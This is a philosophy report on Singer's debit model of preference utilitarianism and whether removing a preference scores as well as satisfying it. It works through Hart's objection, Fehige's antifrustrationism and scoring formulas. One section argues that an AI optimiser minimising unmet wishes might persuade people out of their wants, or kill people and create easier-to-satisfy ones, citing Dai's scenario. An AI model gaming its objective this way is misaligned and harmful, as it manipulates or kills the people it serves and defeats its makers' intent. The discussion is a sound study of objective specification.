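# The debit model of preferences, and why removing a preference can score as well as satisfying it

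## What does it mean to count preferences for and against an outcome?

Preference utilitarianism is the view that the right act is the one that does best by everyone's preferences, weighted by strength. It requires a rule for scoring outcomes that covers preferences that are met, unmet, or no longer held. The philosopher Peter Singer suggested the debit model, in which an unmet preference counts against an outcome and meeting it only cancels that debit. Philosophers disagree about how to score preferences that are no longer held, and the same disagreement arises when people try to specify what an AI system should aim at.

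Suppose Ruth wants the village where she grew up to have a footbridge over its river again. A helper could build the bridge, talk her out of wanting it, or kill her. Building the bridge helps her, killing her is murder, and talking her out of it is at best an odd way to do her a favour. But suppose the helper measures his work by counting the people who still want a footbridge and don't have one. If Ruth was the only such person, he will count zero in all three cases.

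While Ruth is alive, killing her would thwart other things she wants, including staying alive. But once she is dead, she no longer holds that wish or her wish for a bridge, so a count of the unmet wishes that people now hold leaves out both. Other people may want Ruth alive, and their wishes still count, but that is a weak reason for objecting to her murder.

### Preferences, satisfaction and strength

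A preference here is a wish that the world be a certain way. Logicians and economists use the word for a comparison, in which someone prefers A to B. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Preferences*, philosophers commonly take A and B to be states of the world, while economists more often take them to be bundles of goods. Describing states of the world is useful because the names of goods don't specify what someone wants to do with them. A customer who prefers coffee to tea wants to drink coffee, while a merchant who prefers coffee to tea may want to stock it. When A and B are states of the world, the comparison and the wish mean much the same. If Ruth wants the bridge to be there, she prefers a world with the bridge to an otherwise similar world without it. Philosophers who write about welfare mostly call this a desire, and the two words are interchangeable here.

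Something can have a preference without being able to put it into words. Tomasik (2006), in *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, gives the example of a mouse in pain, which presumably never thinks "I wish this pain would stop" but whose wish for it to stop still counts. He is even willing to give a thermostat a minute amount of weight, though most people would not. The theory therefore needs some account of who or what has preferences before anyone can count them.

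A preference is satisfied if what the person prefers is the case, and frustrated if it is not. On the standard view, this has nothing to do with how anyone feels. As Heathwood explains in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, the person need not know that she got what she wanted or feel fulfilled. Ruth's preference that the village build a bridge is satisfied if the village builds one, even if she has moved abroad and never hears of it.

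Some people find this hard to accept as a theory of what is good for Ruth. Derek Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who has what people believe to be a fatal disease. He strongly wants the stranger to recover, they never meet again, and the stranger is later cured without Parfit knowing. If a preference is satisfied whenever the wanted thing happens, and satisfaction is always a benefit, then the cure makes Parfit's life go better, which he thought implausible. One response is to count only the satisfactions that the person is aware of. But Heathwood notes that a spouse's secret affair would then do no harm to someone who never finds out, however much she would have hated it.

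If satisfaction were a feeling, the helper could satisfy Ruth by showing her a doctored photograph of a new bridge. The factual definition rules this out. Forrester (2024), in *The Desire Machine*, compares two imaginary devices to show the limits of this protection. Robert Nozick's experience machine gives people a simulation of any experience they want, but these simulations don't count under a theory that counts satisfied desires, since people's desires about the real world remain unmet. Forrester's own desire machine changes the person's desires instead. After a minor operation, she wants everything that actually happens, so all her desires really are satisfied. She also becomes lethargic, because she has no reason left to change anything. The factual definition therefore doesn't prevent the helper from changing what Ruth wants.

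Preference utilitarianism adds up satisfaction, in this sense, across everyone an act affects. Hedonistic utilitarianism, the older kind, adds up pleasure and pain instead. Tomasik gives the example of a monk who fasts for two weeks in pursuit of a higher calling. The monk may do badly on the hedonistic count but well on the preference count.

Each preference counts in proportion to its strength, meaning how much the person wants the thing. According to Heathwood, most or all desire theorists agree that satisfying a stronger desire is better and frustrating it is worse, but they agree less about whether it matters how long someone has held the desire. Tomasik imagines a universe of two people, in which Chris cares only about building domino towers and Dorothy cares only about preventing them. If Dorothy's wish is twice as strong as Chris's, the best outcome has no towers.

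It is hard to put numbers on the strength of preferences. A theorem due to John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern shows that if a person's preferences among gambles meet four conditions, a set of numbers can represent them. These numbers are unique only up to a positive affine transformation, which means that multiplying them all by the same positive number and adding the same constant to each leaves the preferences they represent unchanged. As Tomasik says, the theorem doesn't settle how to compare one person's numbers with another's, because each person's numbers can be multiplied by a different positive number.

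The freedom to add a constant gets less attention, but it matters more here because it moves the zero. We can score Ruth's bridge as 1 if it stands and 0 if it doesn't, or as 0 and −1. If she wants the bridge in every outcome being compared, both scales rank the outcomes the same way, and none of her choices could show which scale is right. The scales can rank outcomes differently only when her preference exists in some outcomes and not in others. We then have to choose a score for the outcomes without the preference, and the fact that Ruth prefers a world with the bridge to one without it doesn't determine that score.

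Another complication is which preferences belong in the sum. If Ruth wants the bridge only so that her brother can walk to work, and he has retired, telling her so will end the wish, and she will lose nothing. Many theorists therefore count only desires for things wanted for their own sakes. Mistakes of fact raise a similar problem. Heathwood describes longing for a slice of cherry pie without knowing that he has become severely allergic to cherries. The usual response is to count what people would want if they vividly appreciated the facts. (Heathwood himself thinks no change is needed, because eating the pie is good in itself for him but bad for him overall, since being ill will frustrate so many of his other desires.) Either way, ending a preference is sometimes harmless and can even be kind. The hard case is one where Ruth wants something for its own sake and would still want it if she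 knew everything relevant. The rest of this report assumes that she wants the bridge in this way.

### The four conditions

Ruth's preference can be in any of four conditions.

| Condition | Ruth and the bridge |
|---|---|
| Satisfied | She wants the bridge, and it stands |
| Frustrated | She wants the bridge, and there isn't one |
| Never formed | She never came to want a bridge |
| Formed and then ended | She wanted a bridge, and lost the wish or died before there was one |

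Any theory of this family ranks a satisfied desire above a frustrated one. Dietz (2023), in *Making desires satisfied, making satisfied desires*, states a rule that he thinks most desire theorists accept. Under this rule, a state of affairs is good for someone if she has a relevant desire for it and it is the case, and bad for her if she has a relevant desire for it and it is not the case. The rule yields no good or bad for a desire she doesn't have, so comparing an absent desire with a satisfied one requires a further assumption. To set up the problem, Dietz assumes that a life goes better the greater the balance of its goods over its bads. An absent desire then counts as zero and ranks below a satisfied one.

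Other philosophers reject that step. In *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*, Fehige (1998) holds that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal, a view he calls antifrustrationism. In *Absent Desires*, Handfield (2011) argues that the two are incommensurate, so neither is better and they aren't equal. Intuition about very simple worlds doesn't decide between these positions. Tomasik imagines a universe of stars and lifeless planets, and says that nothing seems to matter in it. One can agree with him, assign that universe a value of zero, and still not know whether a universe containing one creature with a single, satisfied wish is any better.

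These answers concern preferences that never formed. People's intuitions conflict about preferences that somebody had and then lost. Heathwood imagines wanting for years to go skydiving on his fortieth birthday and then, as the day approaches, becoming strongly averse to it. It seems right to disregard the old wish, however strong it was and however long he held it. Yet people also carry out the wishes of the dead about their remains, and some think they do so for the dead person's sake, even though that person no longer exists.

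One way to reconcile these reactions is to ask whether the person's original desire was conditional. *Desires with Presuppositions* (2008), a blog post on an article by Kris McDaniel and Ben Bradley, reports their proposal that a desire relates a person to both an object and a condition for the desire to apply. Suppose someone wants an ice cream later, if she still feels like it. If she stops feeling like it, her desire is cancelled rather than satisfied or frustrated. The skydiving wish plausibly carries the same condition, but a wish about one's remains plausibly doesn't, since anyone who has such a wish knows that she will be dead and no longer have it when the time comes.

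This proposal partly helps with Ruth's case. If she wants the bridge only for as long as she goes on wanting it, the helper who talks her out of it has cancelled her preference, and she may have no complaint about that. If she wants the bridge whether or not she later changes her mind, he has arguably left her original preference permanently unmet. But the proposal only sorts preferences by their content, so a theorist who accepts it must still decide how to count an unconditional preference once its holder has lost it.

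If the helper builds the bridge, Ruth's preference is satisfied, and if he does nothing, it is frustrated. Talking her out of it and killing her both leave it "formed and then ended", so his choice depends on where that condition ranks. If an ended preference ranks level with a frustrated one or lower, he gains nothing by ending Ruth's. If it ranks between frustrated and satisfied, he will build when he can, but when a flood makes building impossible, removing the preference scores best. If it ranks level with a satisfied one, he has no reason to prefer building even when building is easy. The debit model gives this last ranking when ended preferences count as zero.

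He could also replace the wish, say by getting Ruth to want the river as it is. That ends one preference and creates another that is already satisfied, so a theory has to score both changes. Yu, in *Hidden Desires*, calls the resulting difficulty the problem of prudential neutrality. The desire theory apparently implies that a person looking after her own interests should be neutral between satisfying a desire she has and replacing it with an equally strong one that she then satisfies. Rival theories can therefore face something like the helper's problem even without the debit model.

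### Objectives for an AI system

An objective, for an AI system, is the quantity that its makers build or train it to make as high as possible. For a chess program it might be the chance of winning; for a system that recommends videos, the minutes that people spend watching. An optimiser is any process that searches through the options open to it for the one that makes this quantity highest. In the simplest design it takes each available action, predicts what would happen, works out the score of the predicted outcome and then picks the action with the best score. (Systems that learn by training are messier. Training on a score need not produce a system that pursues that score, so the argument applies most directly to something that really does rank outcomes this way.)

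Suppose the makers want such a system to look after Ruth's preference, and they tell it to minimise the helper's count of unmet wishes. They want Ruth to get her bridge, but the objective includes neither the bridge nor their disapproval of the alternatives. A world where Ruth is content with her new bridge gets the same count as a world without Ruth. A human helper would probably never consider the second world, because he brings ordinary decency to the job without written instructions. The optimiser can select any outcome its search covers, and a wider search is more likely to include outcomes that the makers forgot to penalise.

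A system that scores satisfying Ruth's preference and removing it equally may still choose removal, because actions that lead to equally scored outcomes seldom have equal chances of working. Suppose an attempt to build the bridge succeeds 90% of the time and an attempt to talk Ruth out of wanting it succeeds 99% of the time. If both successes earn the same score and both failures leave her equally frustrated, persuasion has the higher expected score, so the system picks it. Persuasion also has the advantage that money and time not spent on a bridge can go toward other people's preferences, which are also part of the objective.

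Dai (2010), in *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, quotes a question that a user named DanielLC asked on a utilitarian forum in May 2007. DanielLC wondered whether it would be much easier to change what people want than to change the world, if preference utilitarianism only requires the two to match. Dai then imagines a superintelligent AI whose objective is the sum of the utilities of all the people who ever exist in a given history of the world. He suggests that it might persuade everyone to be more satisfied with things as they are, or kill everyone now alive and create new people who are easier to satisfy. The AI still needs people in the second scenario because satisfied preferences raise its score. It would have no reason to create new people if its objective treated having no preference as being as good as having a satisfied one.

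## What is the debit model, and why was it proposed?

The debit model came out of an argument about eating meat. In 1896 the essayist Leslie Stephen wrote that nobody has a stronger interest in the demand for bacon than the pig, because without it nobody would breed pigs. On this reasoning, a farmer who kills one contented pig and raises another has made up for the loss. In *Taking Life*, a chapter in the third edition of *Practical Ethics*, Singer (2011) calls this the replaceability argument and thinks that many utilitarians must accept it. If the aim is to maximize pleasure in the world, then sentient beings matter only as containers for pleasure, and killing one does no harm as long as another with the same amount of pleasure replaces it.

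The same argument could apply to humans. Singer imagines a society that raises clones as organ donors, genetically altered so that their minds never develop beyond an infant's. The clones live happily until someone kills them painlessly, and they would never have existed if nobody had wanted their organs. Anyone who accepts Stephen's defence of bacon but rejects the clone farm needs to find a difference other than species. Singer wanted to show that persons, meaning beings who are aware of themselves as existing over time, are irreplaceable, but he didn't claim this of every sentient being.

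### Wanting to go on living

McMahan (2025) writes in *Are Animals – and Persons – Morally “Replaceable”?* that Singer was a preference utilitarian in all three editions of *Practical Ethics* (first published in 1979), following his Oxford mentor R. M. Hare. On this theory, an act that goes against someone's preference is wrong unless contrary preferences outweigh that preference. Most persons want to go on living, so killing them is normally wrong. A being with no idea of its own future can't want to have one, so a painless death thwarts nothing it wants.

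Singer illustrates the difference with sleep. An animal that is conscious but not self-conscious falls asleep without expecting or wanting anything for later. If someone kills it in its sleep and another animal takes its place, he says, this is no different from falling asleep and waking up, as far as the first animal's awareness goes. But a person falls asleep with wishes for the future, such as finishing her studies or having children, so her death involves a loss that somebody else's birth doesn't make up for.

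This still leaves open whose preferences to count when an act affects who will exist. The "total" version of utilitarianism counts everyone who ends up existing, while the "prior existence" version counts only those who already exist or will exist whatever the agent does. Singer at first tentatively suggested using the total version for beings who aren't self-conscious and the prior existence version for those who are. The happiness of a replacement would then count for a pig but not for a person. That protects persons, but only by changing the rule exactly where they would otherwise be replaceable. As *Peter Singer on Why Persons are Irreplaceable* (1995) notes, he dropped the suggestion in the second edition of 1993. He now held that preference utilitarianism distinguishes persons from other sentient beings sharply enough for one version to cover them all.

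### Hart's question

In his review of the first edition, the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart doubted that preferences could do this. He pointed out that preference utilitarianism is still a maximising theory, with satisfied preferences in place of pleasure. Singer already allowed that other people's preferences may outweigh even a person's desire to live, so Hart asked, "why cannot they be outweighed by new preferences created to take their place?"

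An invented example illustrates the objection. Under the credit model, the rival to Singer's later view, a satisfied preference adds its strength to the total and a frustrated one subtracts it. Suppose Anna's desire to live has a strength of 10, so the total is 10 if she lives. Suppose also that killing her is the only way to bring Ben into existence, and that he will satisfy all his preferences, which have a combined strength of 25. Killing Anna subtracts 10 and creating Ben adds 25, for a total of 15. The credit model therefore implies that she should be killed, because 15 is more than 10.

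The same calculation applies within a single life. Instead of building Ruth's bridge, her helper might give her several new wishes that are easy to grant. With enough new wishes, the credit model scores this higher than building the bridge, though Ruth could reasonably complain that she never asked for any of them.

### The moral ledger

McMahan reports that Singer took up Hart's question in the second and third editions. The 1995 article uses the second edition as its text and refers to Singer's "moral ledger model", so the ledger was in print by 1993. The 2011 chapter gives the argument in full.

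Singer agrees that preference utilitarians should maximise the satisfaction of preferences, but denies that they should therefore create new preferences to make up for the ones they thwart. His method is to imagine being the person affected. If he imagines having that person's unsatisfied preference, he must want it satisfied, other things being equal, because that is what having the preference means. But whether he would like to acquire a new preference that somebody will then satisfy depends on the preference.

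People sometimes create a desire so that they can satisfy it. They take a walk before a good dinner to work up an appetite, or take supposed aphrodisiacs when they know the circumstances are right. They do this because they already want pleasure, and the new desire is a way of getting it. People don't make themselves thirsty just because there will be plenty of water. Singer concludes that creating a preference and then satisfying it is in itself neither good nor bad.

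It is somewhat unclear what distinguishes appetite from thirst. In the second edition, the test is whether "the experience as a whole" will be desirable. The 1995 article objects that this sounds like classical utilitarianism, in which experiences matter for their own sake, and that it is hard to reconcile with the ledger. The 2011 text answers this by requiring the experience to be desirable in terms of the person's other longstanding preferences. A good appetite is then worth having because it serves a wish the diner had before his walk.

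Singer calls his view the debit model. On this view, creating an unsatisfied preference puts "a debit in a kind of moral ledger", and satisfying the preference "merely cancels out the debit". Ben's satisfied preferences therefore count for zero instead of 25. If Anna lives, her desire to live is satisfied and the balance is zero. If someone kills her to make room for Ben, her frustrated desire leaves a debit of 10 that nothing in Ben's life can offset, so Hart's replacement is no longer justified.

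Singer's wording shifts a little between sentences. At first only an unsatisfied preference enters a debit, but soon afterwards he describes the creation of each preference as a debit that lasts until the preference is satisfied. The final balance is the same either way. So is the treatment of time, since the ledger makes no lasting charge for the wait. If Ruth wants a bridge for thirty years and then gets one, the account returns to zero, just as it would have if the village had built it in a week. (She may of course have wanted it sooner, and that would be a further preference, which the delay frustrated.)

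Singer argues that the ledger also explains some common judgements about having children, which would make it more than a patch to answer Hart. Most people think it wrong to conceive a child who will be miserable for a year or two and then die. Yet they don't think that a couple has a duty to conceive a child who would probably be happy, or even that doing so is a good deed. If satisfied preferences earned credit, it would be hard to see why a possible child's happiness should count for so little when its misery counts for so much. On the debit model, the miserable child has preferences that nobody can satisfy, so creating the child leaves a permanent debit. The happy child's preferences create debits that disappear once the preferences are satisfied.

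Singer also applies the model to two cases from Derek Parfit. One woman is three months pregnant and could cure a defect in the fetus by taking a harmless pill. Another hasn't yet conceived and could avoid the same defect by waiting three months. Neither does, and each has a child with a disability whose life is still worth living. The first child can say that her mother made her life worse than it could have been, but the second can't, because if her mother had waited, a different child would have been born. Many people still find the two women equally to blame. Singer can agree, because both women have, for no good reason, had a child who will probably end up further in debit than a child they could have had. He explains in the same way why it is wrong to keep burning cheap fuel and leave people in later centuries worse off, even though a cleaner policy would have led to different people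 being born.

These explanations give the model some independent support. But a happy child will also have a few preferences that are never satisfied, so the reasoning against conceiving the miserable child also counts, less heavily, against conceiving the happy one. Singer called this a serious objection.

### Thirst, a drug and a red tree

In the thirst example, a person might refuse to become thirsty just because thirst is unpleasant. The pleasure of drinking, on the other hand, could be a reason to become thirsty. McMahan says that a drink can be intensely pleasurable to someone dehydrated enough. To test whether a satisfied preference has value of its own, an example should leave out both the discomfort and the pleasure.

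Parfit's (1984) example of an addictive drug comes close. *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best* discusses theories on which the best life for someone is the one that best fulfils his desires. Parfit imagines offering to inject you with a drug. You would then wake every morning with a very strong desire for another injection. The desire would be neither pleasant nor painful in itself, but it would become very painful if you went without the drug for an hour. The injections would give no pleasure either. You would always have enough of the drug, and you would otherwise spend your days as you do now.

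Hardly anyone would want the drug, even though it would add one very strong, fulfilled desire to each day for the rest of their life. If every fulfilled desire made a life better in proportion to the desire's strength, the drug would make a life much better. The debit model easily explains why people wouldn't want it. The injection only cancels out the craving, so there is no net gain, and there is always some risk that the supply will fail.

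Parfit himself concluded instead that the better desire theories are "global", meaning they count only what a person wants for her life as a whole or for some large part of it. Someone comparing the two lives would prefer the one without the drug, so on a global theory the drug does her no good. But satisfying a global preference can still add value, which the debit model rules out. The drug example is strong evidence against simply adding up satisfied desires, but it doesn't favour the debit model over Parfit's own theory.

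Fehige gives an example without the craving or the wait. Somebody paints a tree red and then gives a woman named Kate a pill that makes her want that tree to be red. Her preference is satisfied from the moment it exists, and she doesn't depend on anyone for a daily supply. Fehige thinks the pill has done her no good. In Singer's terms, the pill creates no debit, because Kate's preference is never unsatisfied.

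It is hard to disagree about Kate, but partly because she has no reason to care about the tree and her wish has no connection with anything else in her life. Suppose instead that a man of fifty comes to love playing the cello and plays in a quartet for the next thirty years. Many people would say that the new preference and its satisfaction made his life better. Defenders of the debit model have to say that the gain came from somewhere else. Perhaps he enjoyed the playing and had always wanted to enjoy himself, or he had been lonely and the quartet gave him the company he had missed. Whether the model is right depends on whether there are such explanations for all the new preferences that seem worth having, and Kate's example can't settle that.

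### Fehige's antifrustrationism

Fehige published his version in 1998 in *Preferences*, a collection he edited with Ulla Wessels, which grew out of a June 1992 conference in Saarbrücken and Saarlouis. The book includes a symposium on possible preferences, to which Singer, Hare and McMahan also contributed. Fehige and Wessels write in the preface that they share the belief that morality is in essence all about welfare, and welfare all about preferences, but that some people now consider this belief unsound and old-fashioned.

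Fehige starts from a similar assumption, that how good or bad a world is depends only on the preferences it contains and whether they are satisfied or frustrated. He argues for antifrustrationism, the view that having a satisfied preference and having no preference are equally good, other things being equal. He rejects the three alternatives, that a satisfied preference is better than none, worse than none, or sometimes better and sometimes worse.

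He draws the consequence that people who describe themselves as maximisers of preference satisfaction should call themselves minimisers of preference frustration. This might look like a mere change of label, and when the set of preferences is fixed, it is one. Let $w_i$ be the strength of preference $i$, let $F$ be the combined strength of all the frustrated preferences in an outcome, and let $W$ be the combined strength of all the preferences in it. If strengths simply add up, the two models give these values:

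$$V_{\text{debit}} = -\sum_{i\ \text{frustrated}} w_i = -F$$

$$V_{\text{credit}} = \sum_{i\ \text{satisfied}} w_i - \sum_{i\ \text{frustrated}} w_i = (W - F) - F = W - 2F$$

If $W$ is the same in every outcome, both values rise exactly when $F$ falls, so the models rank the outcomes in the same order, as the two scales for Ruth's bridge did. Giving Kate her wish about the tree raises $W$ without changing $F$, so the credit value rises and the debit value stays the same.

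The condition that everything else be equal matters because acquiring a new preference can satisfy an older one. Suppose Ruth has wished for years that she could love opera as her brother does. If a teacher brings her to love it and takes her to hear some, the teacher satisfies that wish, and antifrustrationism counts the result as an improvement because it ends an old frustration. Singer's diner, who walks before his meal, is in the same position. So both philosophers need only say that acquiring new interests is pointless unless it serves something else that matters.

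Singer and Fehige agree, then, about the value of a preference that someone creates and satisfies. Both apply the claim to new preferences in existing people and to the preferences of new people. Their claims differ in how much of ethics they are meant to cover. Singer introduced the ledger to explain why creating one preference can't make up for thwarting another, and he could accept it while believing that other things also have value. Fehige's thesis is about the value of whole worlds, and he assumes that only preferences contribute to it. On that assumption, no world can be better than one without preferences, because such a world contains no frustration. Singer was unwilling to accept that a world of flourishing people is no better than a world without preferences, and he could look for some other value that makes it better, while Fehige would have to give up his assumption to do so.

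### Preferences that never form and preferences that end

Both philosophers compare a satisfied preference with one that never formed. Kate could have gone without the pill, and the walker could have stayed at home without an appetite. In Singer's examples about children, the alternative is that the child never exists. None of these examples involves someone who wants something and then stops wanting it.

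Singer says that satisfying a preference cancels its debit, and Fehige says that a satisfied preference is as good as none. Neither statement covers removing a preference. Someone could accept both and still hold that Ruth's wish, once formed, remains a debit until there is a bridge. To conclude that removing the wish also cancels the debit, we need a further rule that a preference which no longer exists counts as zero.

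Singer's use of the ledger conflicts with that rule. His answer to Hart works only if killing Anna leaves a debit of 10 for her unsatisfied desire to live. If the debit vanished with Anna, killing her and creating Ben would come to zero, the same as letting her live, and the model would give her no protection. Leslie Francis, in a comment published with Singer's chapter, takes him to mean that the debit remains, so that killing an animal with preferences about its future leaves debits that its replacement's satisfied preferences don't offset. She also complains that Singer never explains how the debits work, including why enough satisfaction elsewhere couldn't outweigh them.

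McMahan describes a frustrated desire, on the debit view, as a state of permanent privation, but adds in brackets that perhaps ceasing to have the desire would eliminate the privation. He did not need to settle this, because his complaint was that the model gives satisfied desires no positive value. The case of Ruth's helper, however, depends almost entirely on whether losing a desire does eliminate the privation.

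### Singer's later views

By the third edition, Singer had combined the debit model with a second kind of value, which doesn't depend on anyone's preferences and might include pleasure, love or knowledge. He did this to avoid the conclusion that it would have been better if none of us had been born. He admitted that this gave up an advantage of simpler forms of utilitarianism, because he now had two kinds of value and no clear way to weigh one against the other.

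Singer later gave up preference utilitarianism itself. In *The Point of View of the Universe* (2014), he and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek defended hedonistic utilitarianism, the kind of theory he had once criticised for making persons, other things being equal, as replaceable as pigs.

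## When does removing a preference score the same as satisfying it?

Singer and Fehige give a satisfied preference the same value as one that never formed, but their statements don't cover how the score changes when someone stops having a preference. A formula for the debit score makes the effect of this omission easier to see.

### The formula

Give each preference $i$ a strength $w_i$ greater than zero. Give it also a mark $e_i$, which is 1 if the preference is on the account and 0 if it isn't, and a mark $s_i$, which is 1 if the preference is satisfied and 0 if it isn't. The debit score of an outcome is then

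$$V_{\text{debit}} = -\sum_i w_i\, e_i\,(1 - s_i)$$

This is the earlier score $-F$, except that $e_i$ now marks which preferences belong in the sum. Each preference contributes $-w_i$ if it is on the account and unsatisfied, and 0 otherwise, so the score can never rise above 0. Changing $s_i$ from 0 to 1 removes the debit, and so does changing $e_i$ from 1 to 0. If the preference has a strength of 5, either change raises the score by 5.

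On the debit model, satisfying a desire that someone already has therefore still makes her better off, even though creating a desire and then satisfying it does her no good. Dietz counts this in favour of the model, but the model also implies that removing the desire would be just as much of an improvement.

In the same notation, the credit score is

$$V_{\text{credit}} = \sum_i w_i\, e_i\,(2s_i - 1)$$

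In the credit model, an unmet wish of strength 5 contributes −5 and a satisfied one contributes +5. Satisfying the unmet wish raises the score by 10, while removing it raises the score by only 5. The model therefore ranks satisfaction above removal when both are possible, and removal above doing nothing.

Someone could also raise either score by weakening an unmet wish. If Ruth's wish for a bridge falls in strength from 5 to 1, her debit shrinks by 4 even though no bridge has been built. A rule against deleting preferences would therefore not be enough, because making people care less has nearly the same effect.

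Whether removing a preference scores the same as satisfying it depends on what can change $e_i$ to 0. A wish that nobody ever had is clearly not on the account, but it is much less clear whether a wish that somebody had and lost should stay on it.

### Three rules for what stays on the account

The helper in Ruth's village uses what we can call the current count. Under this rule, $e_i$ is 1 only if somebody holds the preference at the moment of scoring. That moment comes after he has acted, so he looks at the village as he has left it and counts the unmet wishes he finds there. (If he used the wishes that people held while he was deciding, Ruth's would still count after he had killed her. That would be a different rule.)

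The current count scores a moment, so it is a poor measure of a whole life. When Ruth dies, her score is 0 whether she got everything she wanted or nothing. One remedy is to score each year of her life and add up the results, which gives the running total:

$$R = \sum_t V_t$$

Here $V_t$ is the current count in year $t$. A wish of strength 5 that goes unmet for three years adds a debit of 15 to the total. If the holder then loses the wish, it adds no further debit, but the 15 stays in the total.

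Under the lasting count, $e_i$ becomes 1 when a preference forms and never returns to 0, so only satisfaction can clear the debit. This rule has to use the strength the preference had while somebody held it. If it used the present strength, a lost preference would have a strength of 0 and its debit would disappear.

These names are working labels, not established terms. They help sort what philosophers have written, since writers on the debit model seldom say which rule they are using.

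Dietz discusses a theory similar to the current count, which leaves out desires a person doesn't have yet. He imagines that someone is about to hypnotise a woman into wanting a copy of *The Song of Roland*. The theory implies that satisfying this desire would not increase her lifetime well-being if we ask before the hypnosis, but would if we ask afterwards. Dietz finds it implausible that the answer should depend on when we ask, even when everything that happens in her life stays the same. The current count is open to the same objection if we use it to judge a life, because it leaves out desires the person no longer has as well as those she doesn't have yet.

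### Ana's three wishes

Suppose Ana wants to finish writing a book (strength 5), to see her sister, who lives abroad (3), and to go on living (8). She is alive, but the first two wishes are unmet. A helper can serve her by getting her the time to finish the book and paying for her sister's visit. He can also kill her painlessly, erase the first two wishes, or leave things as they are. To keep the sums short, suppose Ana has no other wishes and leave out everyone else's.

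Serving her takes two years, and both wishes stay unmet until the end of that time. The other two interventions take effect at once. These are the scores after two years:

| What the helper does | Current count | Lasting count | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serves her | 0 | 0 | −16 |
| Kills her | 0 | −16 | 0 |
| Erases the first two wishes | 0 | −8 | 0 |
| Leaves both wishes unmet | −8 | −8 | −16 |

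In the current count, serving Ana scores 0 because all three of her wishes are satisfied. Killing her also scores 0 because she no longer has any wishes. Erasing the first two scores 0 as well, because the only wish left is her wish to live, which is satisfied.

Ana's strongest wish, to go on living, has no effect on this column. The wish is satisfied while she is alive and off the account once she is dead, so it is never both on the account and frustrated. Raising its strength from 8 to 8,000 would not change any figure in the column. A current count of unmet preferences therefore gives no weight to anyone's wish to stay alive, even though that wish was Singer's main reason for thinking that preference utilitarianism protects persons.

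The lasting count ranks the options much closer to the way most people would. Killing Ana leaves all three wishes unsatisfied, which scores −(5 + 3 + 8) = −16. Erasing the first two wishes scores −8, the same as leaving them unmet, so the helper gains nothing by erasing them. The helper can reach 0 only by satisfying all three wishes.

In the running total, removing Ana's wishes scores better than satisfying them. Serving her adds a debit of 8 for each of the two years she waits, while killing her or erasing the wishes at once adds none. The comparison depends only on how long each method takes. If her sister could come after three months, serving Ana would add a debit of 5 × 2 + 3 × 0.25 = 10.75. If talking her out of both wishes took six months, that would add 8 × 0.5 = 4. Satisfying the wishes would tie with removing them only if both took equally long. Serving her eventually scores better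 than neglecting her, because her total stays at −16 once she has what she wants, whereas neglect adds another debit of 8 every year.

The lasting count also has a problem. Everybody dies, and if Ana dies at ninety still wanting to live, that wish is frustrated whatever the helper did. Serving her would then score −8 and the other three options would each score −16, so killing her now would be no worse than leaving her to live to ninety without her book or her sister's visit. The account can avoid this result only by dividing her wish to live into wishes for particular years. Her wishes for the years she lived would then count as satisfied, and only her wishes for the years she missed would count against the helper.

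Even with that repair, the lasting count can still favor killing someone if other people want it strongly enough. In the National Humanities Center's *Comments on: Taking Life: Animals* (2011), a collection of responses to Singer's chapter, R. G. Frey imagines millions of people who come to intensely want someone dead. Their unmet wishes are debits too. If a crowd's wishes for Ana's death have a combined strength above 16, killing her scores better than serving her even on the lasting count. On the current count, one person's faintest wish for her death would be enough.

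### The two premises

The claim that removing a preference scores the same as satisfying it needs two premises. The first is the debit model, on which a satisfied preference contributes 0. The second is that a debit disappears when its holder stops having the preference, so a removed preference also contributes 0.

If we accept only one of the two premises, satisfying a preference still scores higher than removing it. Take an unmet wish of strength 5. If we accept the debit model but deny that debits lapse, satisfying the wish brings its contribution to 0, while removing it leaves the contribution at −5. If we accept the lapse but use the credit model, satisfying the wish brings its contribution to +5, while removing it brings the contribution to 0.

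The lasting count treats satisfied preferences exactly as the debit model requires but never lets a debit lapse, so the second premise doesn't follow from the first. The Center for Reducing Suffering classes antifrustrationism among the theories on which well-being consists only in avoiding bad things, and notes that it can agree with the intuition that premature death leaves people worse off, for instance by frustrating their preferences. Death could leave people worse off in this way only if their preferences still counted after they died, as they do on the lasting count.

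Singer also seems to reject the lapse. When he raises the objection that even a very happy child will have some unmet desires, he describes each preference as a debit that is "cancelled only when the desire is satisfied". In his example of the miserable child who soon dies, the current count would let the death cancel a debit that he says we can't cancel. The running total would keep the debit for the years of misery, but it doesn't support his reply to Hart, which depends on a killing leaving a debit for the victim's wish to live. If the killing is instant, the victim spends no time wanting to live while that wish is frustrated, so the running total adds nothing for it. Only the lasting count gives the answer he wants in both cases.

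Singer's online replies fit this reading. In the National Humanities Center comments, Mark Bernstein asked how a preference utilitarian could object to being killed and replaced by a clone whose preferences would be better satisfied. Singer gave him the same answer he had given Hart, which again works only if the victim's debits remain after the victim dies.

In the same replies, Singer agreed with Leslie Francis that credits can outweigh debits. He allowed that it might be justifiable to kill one being because another with a much better life would replace it. He didn't say where the credits come from, and they can't come from satisfied preferences if satisfaction only cancels a debit. Presumably they come from the value he had begun to recognise in things like love and knowledge, whether or not anyone has a preference for them. If so, the debit formula covers only part of his view, and his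 total can rise above 0.

McMahan suggests the second premise only in a bracketed remark, where he says that ceasing to have a frustrated desire might perhaps end the privation. He doesn't argue for it.

### Why the second premise is tempting

In *The Empty Universe*, a blog post about Singer's third edition, Kazez (2011) imagines that somebody uses a trick to give you a burning desire for marshmallows. On the debit model, feeding you marshmallows only brings your score from −1 back to 0.

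If the trickster has no marshmallows but reverses the trick, that seems to put things right just as well, and many people would prefer it. Likewise, a cure for the craving in Parfit's addictive drug case would be at least as good as the next injection. In these cases it is natural to think that removing the desire clears the debit. Such cases also make the debit model attractive, so someone who generalises from them can easily adopt both premises.

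McMahan grants that the debit model fits some desires, which he calls conditional, following the philosopher Bernard Williams. Satisfying a conditional desire matters only if the person is going to remain alive, as is often true of the desire for a drink of water. Williams contrasted these with categorical desires, which give a person a reason to go on living so that she can satisfy them. If Ana wants to stay alive partly to finish her book, her death hardly removes the problem of the unfinished book the way it removes the problem of her thirst.

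Ordinary changes of mind also support the second premise. Suppose a boy wants to drive trains at six and has lost all interest by ten. On the lasting count, he still carries the debit at forty, and someone could clear it by making him drive a train. Hardly anyone would think this did him a favour. To avoid that result, we have to let at least some debits lapse.

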